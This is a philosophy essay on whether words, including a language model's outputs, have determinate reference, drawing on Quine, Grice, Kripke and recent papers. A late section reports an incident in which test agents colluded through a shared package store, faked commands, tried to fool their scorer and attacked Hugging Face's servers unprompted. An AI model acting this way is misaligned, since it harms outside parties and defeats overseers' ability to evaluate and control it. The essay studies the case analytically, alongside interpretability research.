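These experiments help explain why Quine's linguist can sensibly start by translating "gavagai" as "rabbit". The linguist and the speakers were probably born with similar tendencies to notice whole animals and to treat certain things as alike. Quine expected something like this, since he thought evolution explains the standards of similarity we use to generalise. But he could accept that the linguist's guess is natural and predicts what speakers will say without accepting that it is the only correct translation.

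The children's choices also fit Quine's rival interpretations. The child who chose the white plastic fixture over the copper pieces showed that she didn't think loose pieces were blickets. Quine's rival to rabbits, however, was undetached rabbit parts, and of the two options only the plastic fixture contains undetached fixture parts. A child who took "blicket" to refer to those parts would therefore have made the same choice, as would one who took it to refer to brief stages of fixtures.

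A psychologist who asked a child whether the blicket is "the whole thing or just this part" would face the same difficulty as the linguist who asked about "the same gavagai". The problems with white rabbits and ears are a better objection to the idea that the word refers to parts than the child's preference for the plastic fixture is.

Reassigning every word to the complements of things also leaves the experimental results unchanged. If "blicket" refers to the complements of fixtures, "point to" is reassigned to match, and the child still does what the experimenter asked by pointing at the fixture. Similarly, Baldwin's infants discover which toy the adult is looking at and later use the new word for it, but their success is compatible with both the usual assignment and the complement one.

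Quine was wrong about when children learn to distinguish objects from stuff, but this mistake alone doesn't undermine the inscrutability of reference, because his argument for inscrutability doesn't depend on when they learn it.

### A shared bias as a fact about speakers

An opponent could still argue that children's biases help fix what their words mean. Children who have never met extend the word "blicket" in the same way to objects they have never heard called blickets. Their teachers can't have trained them to extend this word, because the experimenters invented it. A psychologist explaining the agreement has to mention what the children have in common. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Quine counted psychology as a science, so he had no general reason to ignore its findings.

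This argument gives some reason to doubt Quine's comparison of speakers to bushes that differ inside but have been trimmed to the same outward shape. The children seem to agree because their minds are alike before anyone has had much chance to train them.

A shared bias could also help speakers communicate their intentions. An adult who says "rabbit" to a child can expect the child to think of the whole animal, so she has reason to expect the child to recognise her intention. If she wanted the child to think of an ear, she would normally have to do more, such as touch the ear or contrast it with the rest of the rabbit.

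If a community's children attended first to what things are made of, they might take the copper fixture's name to mean copper. If the whole community went on using the word that way, it would presumably mean copper. So biases can affect what words mean by affecting how people use them. Quine could agree, because people in this community would apply the word to loose pieces of copper, while English-speaking two-year-olds would not.

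To show that a bias fixes something that dispositions to speak leave open, the opponent needs two communities with the same dispositions but different biases. The children in one might follow each rabbit as a single lasting thing, while those in the other link one brief appearance to the next, and both groups might end up answering every question the same way. Psychologists couldn't detect the difference from the children's choices alone, but they might by studying the children's brains.

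The opponent could then say that "rabbit" refers to lasting animals in one community and to stages in the other, because that is what each community's children learned to recognise. This is a reasonable proposal about how minds give words their meaning, but it depends on the premise that a word refers to whatever the learning process picks out. Quine would reject that premise, pointing out that people from the two communities could talk to each other all their lives without finding a sentence about rabbits that they disagreed on.

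## What a language model's words refer to

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which ancient writers were interested in flying animals, and it answers, "Aristotle wrote about bats." Nearly every reader will take this to mean the Greek philosopher and the flying mammals. But "Aristotle" was also the first name of the shipping magnate Onassis, and "bats" can refer to sports equipment. If a zoologist had written the sentence, Grice's followers would say that her intentions settled what it was about, and Kripke would point to the name's history. A language model learned both words largely from text, and it is doubtful whether it intends anything.

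Most philosophers who have written about this ask about the semantic reference of the words in a model's output. Whether the model itself refers to anything is a question about speaker's reference, and it may have a different answer.

### No intentions, no meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the chatbot's sentence isn't literally about anything. Their argument has two premises:

1. Words have a literal meaning on an occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions and beliefs.
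2. Language models have no such intentions or beliefs.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

Cases like Sita's remark about the bat were meant to support the first premise. The attitudes that premise requires are modest, since a speaker needn't be able to put them into words.

The second premise rests on how models process text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number. It chooses the pieces by how often they occur, not by what they mean, so "ee" is more likely to be a token than "aa". The model then works with vectors, which are lists of numbers that encode the tokens. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye see nothing in the vectors that marks them as language. Training adjusts the model to predict the next token. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that if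 the model has any beliefs, they are about which tokens tend to occur together.

They contrast this with the example of Sita. Somebody asks her how to get from Jackson Heights, in Queens, to New York University. She remembers that the F train stops near the university and tells them this because she wants to help. A model calculates how probable each possible next token is, and the program picks one, partly at random.

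This description is broadly accurate, but it doesn't establish the second premise. One could describe Sita's neurons without mentioning trains, and she would still have beliefs about trains. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, make a similar point about photocopiers. A photocopier responds only to ink, but it reliably turns pages of words into pages of words. The important question is whether the low-level process keeps track of the right larger features. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, adds that most models can memorise only a small part of their training text, so they need another way to predict the rest. A model could predict sentences about the subway by storing information about it, but only evidence about the model's internal states could show whether it does this.

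Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that "bat" gets the same vector whether it refers to animals or equipment. That is true of the initial vector, but the model then revises each vector based on the surrounding text. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) cites a 2019 study of the language model BERT by Andy Coenen and colleagues, in which the revised vectors for an ambiguous word formed separate groups for its different senses. So after a question about flying animals, the vector for "bats" will probably fall in the group for the animal sense. This difference between vectors means that something in the model can distinguish the two words, though it isn't yet an intention.

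If a language model's outputs are meaningless, we need to explain why people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine an ant whose trail in the sand looks like "A bat is stuck in the window." The trail is meaningless, but Sita, who sees it, can hardly help reading it as though an English speaker had written it. They call the meaning she gives it "ersatz", and they think model outputs have only this kind of meaning. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it outputs "Bats can." The user assumes that "bats" refers to animals, because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant and obviously false. Users who choose the reading most likely to be informative often gain true beliefs.

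This explains how she chooses a reading, but not why that reading is so often true. The ant's trail would be true only by luck. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could add that people who knew about bats wrote the training text, so the model's outputs carry information about bats, much as spots carry information about measles. Their position is then consistent, but it awkwardly implies that a chatbot that misstates a medicine's dose to a patient hasn't literally told her anything false.

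### The designers' intentions

Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, agrees that meaning requires intentions somewhere, but finds them in the people who built the model. He imagines that he and his son, both called Samuel, share an email account. Their bank's computer sends messages addressed to "Samuel", some for the father and some for the son. Nobody at the bank has either man in mind, but each message refers to one of them because the bank and its customers set up the system for that purpose. A thermostat that displays the temperature can also display a truth without intending anything. Designers built language models to give true answers, so when this works, a model's output "Aristotle wrote about bats" is a true sentence about Aristotle.

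The bank's record connects each message with one customer, but a chatbot has no such record for "Aristotle". Wheeler suggests that a model treats a name more or less as a detailed description, and uses the rest of the conversation to distinguish between people who share the name. This may well be how a model distinguishes the philosopher from the magnate. But Kripke's examples suggest that a name can refer to someone who doesn't fit the description. If descriptions alone determined what a name refers to, a model that had learned mostly falsehoods about Aristotle might refer to somebody else when it used his name.

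Lederman and Mahowald had already rejected an appeal to the creators' intentions. Suppose one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another builds the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second team's copy produced meaningful text. Wheeler could accept this difference between the copies, since a row of pebbles that someone laid out as a message also differs in meaning from an identical row left by the tide.

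Appealing to the designers' intentions does little to help Wheeler answer Quine. The designers presumably intended the chatbot's words to mean whatever those words mean in English. But if no fact settles whether the English word "bat" refers to bats or to their complements, an intention to follow English doesn't settle it either.

### Reference inherited from training text

Mandelkern and Linzen rely on the history of words instead. They imagine a logic student, Luke, who has read a single sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The sentence wrongly credited Peano with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he still says something about Peano, because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. If ants traced the same sentence in sand, it wouldn't be about anyone. A model's training text is more like what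 Luke read than like the ants' trail. People wrote it, and their uses of "Aristotle" go back to Aristotle, whether or not the model can find this out.

Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers, though they don't claim to have proved that the words do refer. They give the example of Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and sends his replies. Most people would say that Izzy could learn to talk about Peano. The example is good evidence that reference doesn't require perceiving anything except text. It is weaker evidence about intentions, because Izzy is a person who presumably wants someone to let him out when he writes "Get me out of here!"

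Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that acquiring a word from a community isn't enough to preserve its reference. They point to Kripke's requirement that each new user intend to keep the reference the same, which someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to an aardvark doesn't meet.

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, replies that this intention matters only because it keeps a name tied to its bearer. He thinks a person needs it when she first picks up a name, but then goes on referring to the same thing unless she decides to use the name differently. In a model, training takes the place of the intention, because it adjusts the model to use names as the training text does. Koch assumes that models have no mental states, so his argument doesn't depend on their having intentions. His conclusion is about semantic reference, and he leaves open whether a model itself refers to Aristotle.

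Koch claims that models use words "in just the same way" as their training texts do, but Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, finds this implausible. Those texts may record people describing a beach ball in front of them as red, or apologising to one another. A text-only model can't describe an object in front of it, and perhaps it can't apologise either. Koch could accept this, because his argument only requires that the words keep their reference.

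Wheeler has a more serious objection: training uses texts only as data about which words follow which. He compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what the books say. He relies partly on ChatGPT's answers to questions about how it works, which are weak evidence because they mostly repeat what people have published about such systems. Training also differs from counting in that it leaves a model using "Aristotle" much as its sources did, while counting "and" doesn't teach anyone to use the word.

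Green prefers a different argument, based on J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act. This is the act of uttering words as words of a particular language, in a way that is sensitive to its grammar. If Green says "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that it is a Swahili sentence made up of a noun and a verb, his words still mean that the dog barks. Dust that settled in the same pattern would mean nothing, because grammar had no part in producing it. Models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that their words are real words with their usual meanings. This conclusion applies to "wrote" and "about" as well as to names.

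But grammar can't connect "bats" with bats. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a language, English*, which has the syntax of English but very different meanings. A model trained on the writings of English* speakers could be exactly like one trained on ours, including in its sensitivity to grammar. If the models' words refer at all, "bats" presumably refers to different things in each model's outputs. Green therefore has to say which community's language a model is using, and the obvious way to do so is to appeal to the history of its training text.

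That history doesn't always point to one person. Millions of people are called Muhammad, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye worry that if a famous boxer is the main source of the name in the training text, a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score will be talking about the boxer. Green would treat such a name as ambiguous. Context usually shows who an answer is about. If an answer about Aristotle mentions Jackie Onassis, for example, that suggests it is about Aristotle Onassis rather than the philosopher. Sometimes there may be no fact about which person the name refers to, but Green points out that people, too, are occasionally ambiguous without realising it.

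### A name the model made up

Lederman and Mahowald first defend the idea that models are like libraries, which pass on what people have written and add no claims of their own. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. They call this derivative reference. A program that copied single words at random from books would also produce words that refer. But if it happened to produce "Aristotle wrote about bats", they think the whole sentence would mean nothing, because the words would have been combined by accident. Modern models differ from this program because they are sensitive to whether their training text is intelligible, and would produce gibberish if developers trained them on it.

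Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models aren't sensitive to intelligibility, because training on English* would produce the same model as training on English. This example doesn't seem to support their claim. If the speakers of both languages write the same texts, the same sentences are intelligible in each, and only their meanings differ. A photocopier would also make the same marks in both communities, yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what the original does.

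Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for the library view. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for that person and state true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but presumably nobody in the training text had called him that, so the name can't have inherited its reference from there. They also describe a harder test, in which a model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts. They expect models to pass this test, and their argument assumes that models do.

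A defender of the library view has to find some human intentions from which "Marion Starlight" borrows its reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider several sources besides the designers:

- People who rate a model's answers help to train it, but models without this training also seem to produce meaningful text.
- The user may intend the new name to refer to whoever the answer describes. But a program that generated prompts at random could produce the same request by chance, and they think the answer would still be about Robespierre.
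- Readers may give the name its reference. They find this the most promising option, but it is hard to see why readers couldn't then do the same for marks left by the wind.

It would be simpler to say that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre. Some philosophers hold that a system has intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well enough, and for them this simplicity is evidence that models have intentions.

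A defender of the library view could also reply that "Marion Starlight" refers to whoever fits the facts in the answer, much as a detective might use "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed the murders. The older words in the answer could have inherited their reference from the training text. Koch allows that models might introduce names by description in this way.

The two explanations lead to different conclusions when a model gets its facts wrong. Suppose most of what it wrote about "Marion Starlight" were true of Danton, but when the user guessed "Robespierre", the model confirmed the guess and answered later questions accordingly. The description would support Danton as the referent, but the later answers would be some evidence that the model had used the name for Robespierre all along.

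### Meaning from relations between words

Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy responded to Mandelkern and Linzen in 2024 as internalists, who hold that meaning depends on what is in a language user's mind. Søgaard counts Baggio and Murphy among those who think models learn how words relate to one another but not what the words refer to. An internalist can accept that history matters for a name like "Aristotle" and still doubt that it explains the meaning of most other words.

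Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, support this doubt with an example. We can imagine postage stamps made of glass, larger than a house, or made from scent by intelligent ants. Nobody had come across any of these when they learned the word "stamp", but we can recognise them as stamps because someone pays for them and attaches them to letters for delivery. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that a word's meaning comes mainly from its relations to other concepts, and that reference is one optional part of it. On this view, a model that relates "bat" correctly to "wing", "mammal" and "cave" has part of the word's meaning, even if it has never encountered a bat.

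Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine an octopus that listens in on two people's messages and learns to predict how they use "coconut". If someone asked it to find a coconut, it wouldn't know what to look for. Piantadosi and Hill reply that the octopus lacks one part of the meaning of "coconut", much as people lacked part of the meaning of "water" before they knew it was H₂O.

They also claim that having the right relations between concepts allows one to determine reference. Quine's proxy functions are a problem for this claim. If we reassign "bat" to the complements of bats and every other word to match, the following all stay the same:

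- which words the model is likely to produce after which,
- which sentences it accepts and what it infers from them, and
- how far apart its vectors are.

These are facts about words and vectors, and the function changes only the objects we assign to them. The relations exclude some assignments. For example, "bat" and "bird" can't refer to the same things if the model is right that no bat is a bird. But any relations we add will fit the complements as well as the bats.

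Hattiangadi and Schoubye reach a similar conclusion about "and". A sentence that joins two others with "and" is true only if both are true. An electrical circuit can follow the same pattern, producing a high voltage only if both input voltages are high. So following the pattern isn't enough to make something mean "and".

### Matching representations without a dictionary

Relations between words may still reveal a good deal about the world. Suppose you have two maps of the same country, one labeled in a script you can't read. If the towns are irregularly spaced, you can turn one map until its dots line up with those on the other, then see which names match. Researchers can try to match a model's vectors with another set of vectors in the same way, without any examples of matching pairs.

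Piantadosi and Hill cite a 2017 study by Guillaume Lample and colleagues, who matched word vectors from different languages and used them to translate, without being told which words meant the same. They also cite work by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021), in which a model trained only on text captured important features of how colours are arranged by similarity. In another 2021 study, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick found that models needed only a few examples to connect an arrangement like this, learned from text, with the real one. This suggests that the models already had most of the structure, although they needed some matched pairs, unlike in Lample's study.

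More recently, Søgaard has reported very similar arrangements of vectors between models with different designs, citing Jha and colleagues (2025), and between models of language and models of vision. He argues that if models had learned only how words relate to one another, researchers couldn't extract a bilingual dictionary from their vectors without paired examples. He concludes that models have at least "weak" referential semantics, which connects their words with some other representation of the world, while the "strong" kind would connect them with the world itself.

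These results are good evidence that text contains information about the things people write about, and that models learn some of it. They count against the view that a text-only model learns only grammar. Agreement between a language model and a vision model is more informative than agreement between two language models, which might agree because they share the mistakes in much the same internet text.

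A match between two structures establishes less if they are symmetrical, because they then match in more than one way. A square fits over an identical square in eight ways, counting rotations and reflections, while a lopsided shape may fit over its copy in only one. If the arrangement of colours were perfectly symmetrical, a model's "red" would match green as well as it matched red. People's colour judgements aren't that regular, and a map of thousands of words is probably very lopsided, so there may be just one good match.

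But even a unique match only pairs one set of representations with another. Suppose a language model's vector for "bat" matches a vision model's vector for pictures of bats. The match is equally good whether we say that both vectors are about bats or that both are about the complements of bats.

These researchers produced a dictionary without a single conversation, whereas Quine's linguist has to question speakers. But Quine never denied that translators could succeed, and his argument about reference allows them to agree on how to translate every sentence.

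### Functions and profiles

Another approach tries to explain what would connect a model's vectors to things outside it. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, describes an account that Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière published the same year. They think an internal state refers to something only if it carries information about that thing and a process of selection has given it the function of doing so. A smoke alarm meets both conditions, because its circuit responds to smoke and its makers kept the design for that reason. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model's states can carry information about bats indirectly, through what people have written, so the model doesn't need senses of its own.

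In an earlier version of their paper, they argued that models gain this connection mainly when people rate their answers, because the raters hold the answers to a standard of truth. Søgaard objects that a model might already be so good that the ratings change nothing in it. He finds it absurd that the rated model would then refer to things while an identical unrated copy would not. But selection can preserve things as well as change them, as it does with a gene that already works well. Anyone who accepts Putnam's example of the two women and "water" already agrees that speakers who are alike inside can differ in reference because of their histories. Lederman and Mahowald's point that unrated models also seem to produce meaningful text is harder to answer.

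Selection explains why a state that tracks bats isn't about the sheets of paper on which people described them. It doesn't distinguish bats from their stages, since a state that carries information about one also carries information about the other. The raters wouldn't help either, because an answer that is true of bats remains true when we reinterpret all its words in terms of complements.

Rhee accepts much of this account but thinks it describes reference too narrowly, as a link between one word and one thing. We never observe such links in other people. We judge that someone is talking about Paris from how she answers questions, accepts corrections and distinguishes the French city from the one in Texas. Rhee calls the collection of descriptions, memories, inferences and practices behind an expression its "referential profile". Models don't have memories or bodies, but training on human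 writing can turn traces of these profiles into stable relations between numbers. Rhee thinks any reference that models have derives from what people have done with language.

The idea of a profile fits our example well, because a model that connects "Aristotle" with Stagira, Alexander and the four causes will keep the philosopher apart from the magnate over a long conversation. A bare causal chain doesn't explain how. Rhee's starting point, that we judge what others refer to from their public performance, is also close to Quine's. But a proxy function preserves descriptions, corrections and inferences, so a profile can't show that "Aristotle" refers to the philosopher and not to everything except him.

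### What a camera would add

If Quine is right, no fact makes the zoologist's word "bat" refer to bats rather than to their complements, so her word has no fixed reference that the chatbot's lacks. We can still take English at face value and say that the chatbot's "bat" refers to bats, as we do with our neighbours' word.

They differ, though, in what connects their sentences to the world. The zoologist says yes to "There's a bat" when certain patterns of light reach her eyes, and for Quine this makes the translation of the whole sentence firm. A text-only model receives no such patterns. It may output "yes" to "There's a bat" after a user writes that something furry is hanging upside down in the attic, but this connects the sentence only to other sentences.

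For that reason, the model's behaviour leaves more about meaning undetermined than the zoologist's does. Suppose that in English*, people say "There's a bat" when they see an owl. A linguist could discover this as soon as an owl flew past. But no conversation with a text-only model would show whether it had learned English or English*, because it would give the same answers in either case. So the behaviour of a text-only model, taken by itself, doesn't settle what whole observation sentences mean, let alone what their words refer to. To rule out English*, we have to look at the people who wrote the model's training text and the people who talk to it.

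Many current models accept images as well as text, so we can show such a model a series of photographs and ask each time whether there is a bat. The photographs that change its answer from no to yes correspond to the affirmative stimulus meaning that Quine defined for people. A model trained on English* text and photographs captioned by its speakers would answer yes when shown the owl. Green's doubts about describing a red beach ball apply much less to a model that receives a picture of the ball. Piantadosi and Hill cite studies from 2016 and 2021 in which models trained on images and text matched human judgements better than models trained on text alone.

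Images don't determine which objects a language model's words refer to, since a photograph of a bat also shows parts of a bat and one stage of its life.

Actions can also be evidence of what a model's words refer to. If a robot controlled by a model picks up a cricket bat when someone asks for "the bat", the word helps to explain what the robot did, much as Devitt thought the word "cat" helped to explain why a woman stroked Nana. This is a reason to think the word refers to cricket bats rather than owls. The robot can also look again, ask questions and respond to corrections, as a child does. But, as with Nana, none of this shows that the word refers to bats rather than their stages.

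Giving a language model cameras and robot arms would make little difference to what its word "Aristotle" refers to. Nobody alive has seen the man, so the zoologist also depends on what other people have said and written.

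## Whether a language model's intentions can be read from its text or internal states

The history of a model's training text may explain why its word "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle, but not what the model was trying to do when it produced the word. That sort of question became practical in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing language-model agents, which run programs and take many steps without further instructions. Hundreds of them broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although OpenAI had not told them to.

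### Inferring a motive from conduct

OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days examining the agents' messages and written reasoning. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents' main motive was apparently to learn how an automated scorer would judge their work.

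The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag to prove it had succeeded. The test's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into this way. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face.

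The investigators considered several motives, which would lead to different conduct:

| Main motive | What agents with this motive would probably do |
|---|---|
| Finding solutions to their own tasks | Look for the flag, and stop once they had it |
| Learning how the scorer worked | Go on investigating the scorer after they could produce the flag |
| Helping other agents | Share discoveries and take risks that could benefit only others |

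The agents took less than four hours to work out how to calculate the flag for any task, according to a summary that Greenblatt (2026) posted under the report's title. They could then have submitted their flags and stopped, but they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, as Cotra also stressed in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). They searched Hugging Face partly for records of earlier test runs that would show how the scorer worked. This behavior is hard to explain if all they wanted was the flags.

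The explanation also depends on what the agents believed. After reading a paper about ExploitGym, they concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its calculated flag, and sometimes warned newcomers not to look. But OpenAI hadn't included this check, so the calculated flags would have earned full marks. As with Karl and his umbrella, an interpreter has to work out the belief and the desire together. Agents that didn't care about their scores might also have held back their flags, but they would have had no reason to worry about poisoning.

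Some agents set up "trip-wires", scripts that would send the others information about the scorer after the agent had submitted its work and shut down. A trip-wire could not help its owner and might make it fail the test, so concern for other agents seems to have played a part. But the agent that invented trip-wires deleted its own trip-wire minutes before submitting, because it thought the risk to its task was too great. Another agent, under pressure to end its run early for the sake of an experiment, reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This could be generosity, or the agent may have thought it had nothing left to lose.

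The investigators also had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them, in solutions or other agents' records in 89, and in helping other agents in 21. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these judgements carefully, and they thought the two leading motives were often hard to separate. An agent might want the record of an earlier run for the solution it contained or for clues about the scorer. The agents' behaviour once they could calculate the flags is therefore better evidence than the percentages.

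The conclusion could still be wrong. The classifier, GPT-5.6 Sol, also powered about 5% of the attacking agents, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands that agents had faked, although all the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests. These are ordinary problems with evidence, like the boot prints that fit two neighbours, and more transcripts or a more reliable classifier might solve them.

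### Messages to other agents

The case also provides unusually good evidence about communicative intentions. The agent that started the main message board noticed that it could create directories in the shared store and that other agents were using the store. It reasoned that it could communicate through the directories' names, and created one whose name asked for ideas about its task. If we take this reasoning at face value, the agent wanted others to respond because they recognised its request, much as Grice's analysis requires.

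The agents began their messages with "zz", which put the messages at the top because the tool for reading the store listed entries in reverse alphabetical order. Another prefix from the end of the alphabet might have worked as well, but each agent had a reason to use the one the others used. This closely resembles what Lewis called a convention, and like the roofers' "Ho!", it grew out of one speaker's attempt to get a message across.

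Some agents set off their own trip-wires by accident, then posted corrections so that the others wouldn't think the signal had come from the scorer. So the signals could be wrong about the scorer, like the bell rings that mean a bus is full in Grice's example, and unlike the spots that mean measles. The faked commands were more like the handkerchief planted to frame someone for murder in another of his examples, because the plan would have failed if the scorer had recognised the agents' intention.

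The agents adjusted what they wrote to what the others were likely to conclude from it, which is at least a large part of what we expect from someone who intends to communicate. An opponent can reply that a model trained on human writing will produce text that reads like a plan to communicate, whether or not it has one. An OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some situations, so the messages may have been a habit. But a habit of posting requests doesn't easily explain why an agent would correct a false alarm it had caused by accident.

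### The same motive with different objects

Suppose that "scorer", in the agents' reasoning, refers to everything except the scorer, and that we reinterpret all their other words and thoughts to match. The agents then want to learn about everything except the scorer, and they "learn" about it, in the reinterpreted sense, by setting the same trip-wires. They also post the same messages and attack the same company. We can't give this motive its own row in the table, because the row for the scorer already lists everything this motive predicts.

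So the evidence that the agents were more interested in the scorer than in solutions doesn't show that they had the scorer in mind rather than its complement. The investigators didn't need to show this. They wanted to know why the agents attacked Hugging Face and, by implication, what such agents might do next, and the answer is the same whichever of the two the agents had in mind.

### Looking for attitudes inside a network

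The investigators had little but text to work with, because OpenAI had deactivated the model behind about 95% of the agents and they couldn't run it. Researchers with access to a network can record its activations, the numbers its artificial neurons produce as it processes text, and change them to see what happens. Trying to explain what a network does from its internal workings is called mechanistic interpretability.

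The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that interpretability research should aim to discover a system's propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is raining or intending to eat lunch. He points out that knowing which concepts are active isn't enough, because the concepts of killing and of humans would be active both in a system that aimed to kill humans and in one that aimed not to. Similarly, a system that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened or may be trying to cause one.

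Chalmers proposes a "thought log", a running list of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that moving the queen to a certain square will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. He presents this as a version of Lewis's problem about Karl, but he starts with the computational facts about a network, including its structure, activations and history, and relevant facts about its surroundings. Researchers already have nearly all the facts about the network itself, whereas nobody could collect all the physical facts about Karl.

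They still need principles that connect these facts with attitudes. Chalmers describes two kinds of principle, which philosophers often combine. According to the first, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about, usually because the two occur together. According to the second, what a state represents depends on how the system uses it, for instance on what the state leads the system to do.

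Kenneth Li and colleagues used both principles in an experiment published in 2023. They trained a network to play the board game Othello, and then trained a probe, a separate program that reads the network's activations, to tell which squares held black or white pieces. The probe's success showed that the activations carried information about the board, but the network might not have been using it. To test this, the researchers changed the activations so that the probe read a white piece on a particular square instead of a black one. The network then made moves that suited a white piece there.

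For larger models, researchers often use a sparse auto-encoder, a second network that represents a model's activations using a very large number of units, only a few of which are active at once. When Anthropic applied one to its model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, the largest version had 34 million units. Just under half seemed to have a meaning that people could recognise, although Claude did much of the judging. One unit responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, and when the researchers amplified the unit, the model kept mentioning the bridge. However, other bridges could also activate the unit.

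These methods are better at finding concepts and beliefs than intentions. To train a probe, researchers need an independent way to check whether what the network represents is true. They can easily check the state of an Othello board, but there is no obvious equivalent for a goal. Auto-encoders mostly find single concepts. Jiahai Feng and colleagues (2024) made some progress towards whole propositions by finding how a model connects a name with a country when its text mentions several people and places. They could then tell from the model's internal states that, for example, Greg lives in Italy, but only for the kinds of statement they had prepared for.

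A model's written reasoning has the advantage of already being in sentences, which often mention goals. But in 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues found that models often give false explanations of why they reached an answer. An agent's statement that it attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer could also be false, which is another reason to rely mainly on what the agents did.

Neither of the principles Chalmers describes, one based on information and the other on use, rules out Quine's alternatives. Those alternatives fit the Golden Gate unit as well as they fitted a state that tracks bats. Chalmers says that theories based on use often leave a state's content indeterminate. He suggests that information works well for perception and use for more abstract concepts, but combining the two principles doesn't help if the alternatives satisfy both.

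### Planning to write "rabbit"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic came closer to finding an intention. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model might have written the second line one word at a time and chosen a rhyme only at the end, or it might have chosen the rhyme first and then written a line that led to it.

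The researchers found that internal features associated with "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green", which didn't rhyme. The early activity therefore helped determine both the last word and the words that led up to it.

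This result is a problem for the argument that a model can't plan because it only calculates the next token. The model produces one token at a time, but the calculation can depend on a word it won't produce until later. A state that occurs before an action, represents it and guides the steps towards it does much of what we expect an intention to do. However, the researchers could see this only through a simplified copy of the model, and they said their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

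If the model intended anything, it intended to end the line with a particular word. Nothing in the experiment suggests that it also intended a reader to recognise this intention, as Grice would require. The experiment also doesn't show what "rabbit" refers to, because the plan would succeed on any of Quine's readings of the word.

### Asking a model whether it meant a word

Searle claimed to know what he meant by "rabbit" from his own case. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether a model has any comparable knowledge. He asked a model to respond to a sentence, such as one about a crooked painting, with the first word that came to mind. He then put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's answer as though the model had written it, and asked whether it had meant to say that. Models usually said the word was an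 accident.

Lindsey then repeated the test, but added a pattern of activity associated with bread to the models' activations at a point before the word appeared. The models now accepted "bread" more often as what they had meant, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Adding a pattern for some other word didn't have this effect. The text of the conversation was the same in both versions, so the answer depended on the models' earlier internal states as well as the text.

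The added pattern may have made bread seem relevant to the conversation, so that the word no longer looked out of place. The model could then have judged that it had meant the word because the word seemed to fit, without consulting anything like an intention. People may sometimes do the same when asked whether they meant what they said. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the model checked what it had been about to say, although the result looks like such a check.

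The ability is also unreliable. In another test, Lindsey added a pattern for some concept and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. The best model detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time. A model's report of what it meant is therefore weak evidence on its own, and, as with Searle's report, we can't use it to determine whether the model meant bread or a stand-in for bread.

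### Several explanations of one network

Anyone who says a network contains a plan or a belief is claiming that certain internal states play a particular role in its calculations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests of such claims ever rule out all but one explanation. They used networks small enough that they could list every possible explanation.

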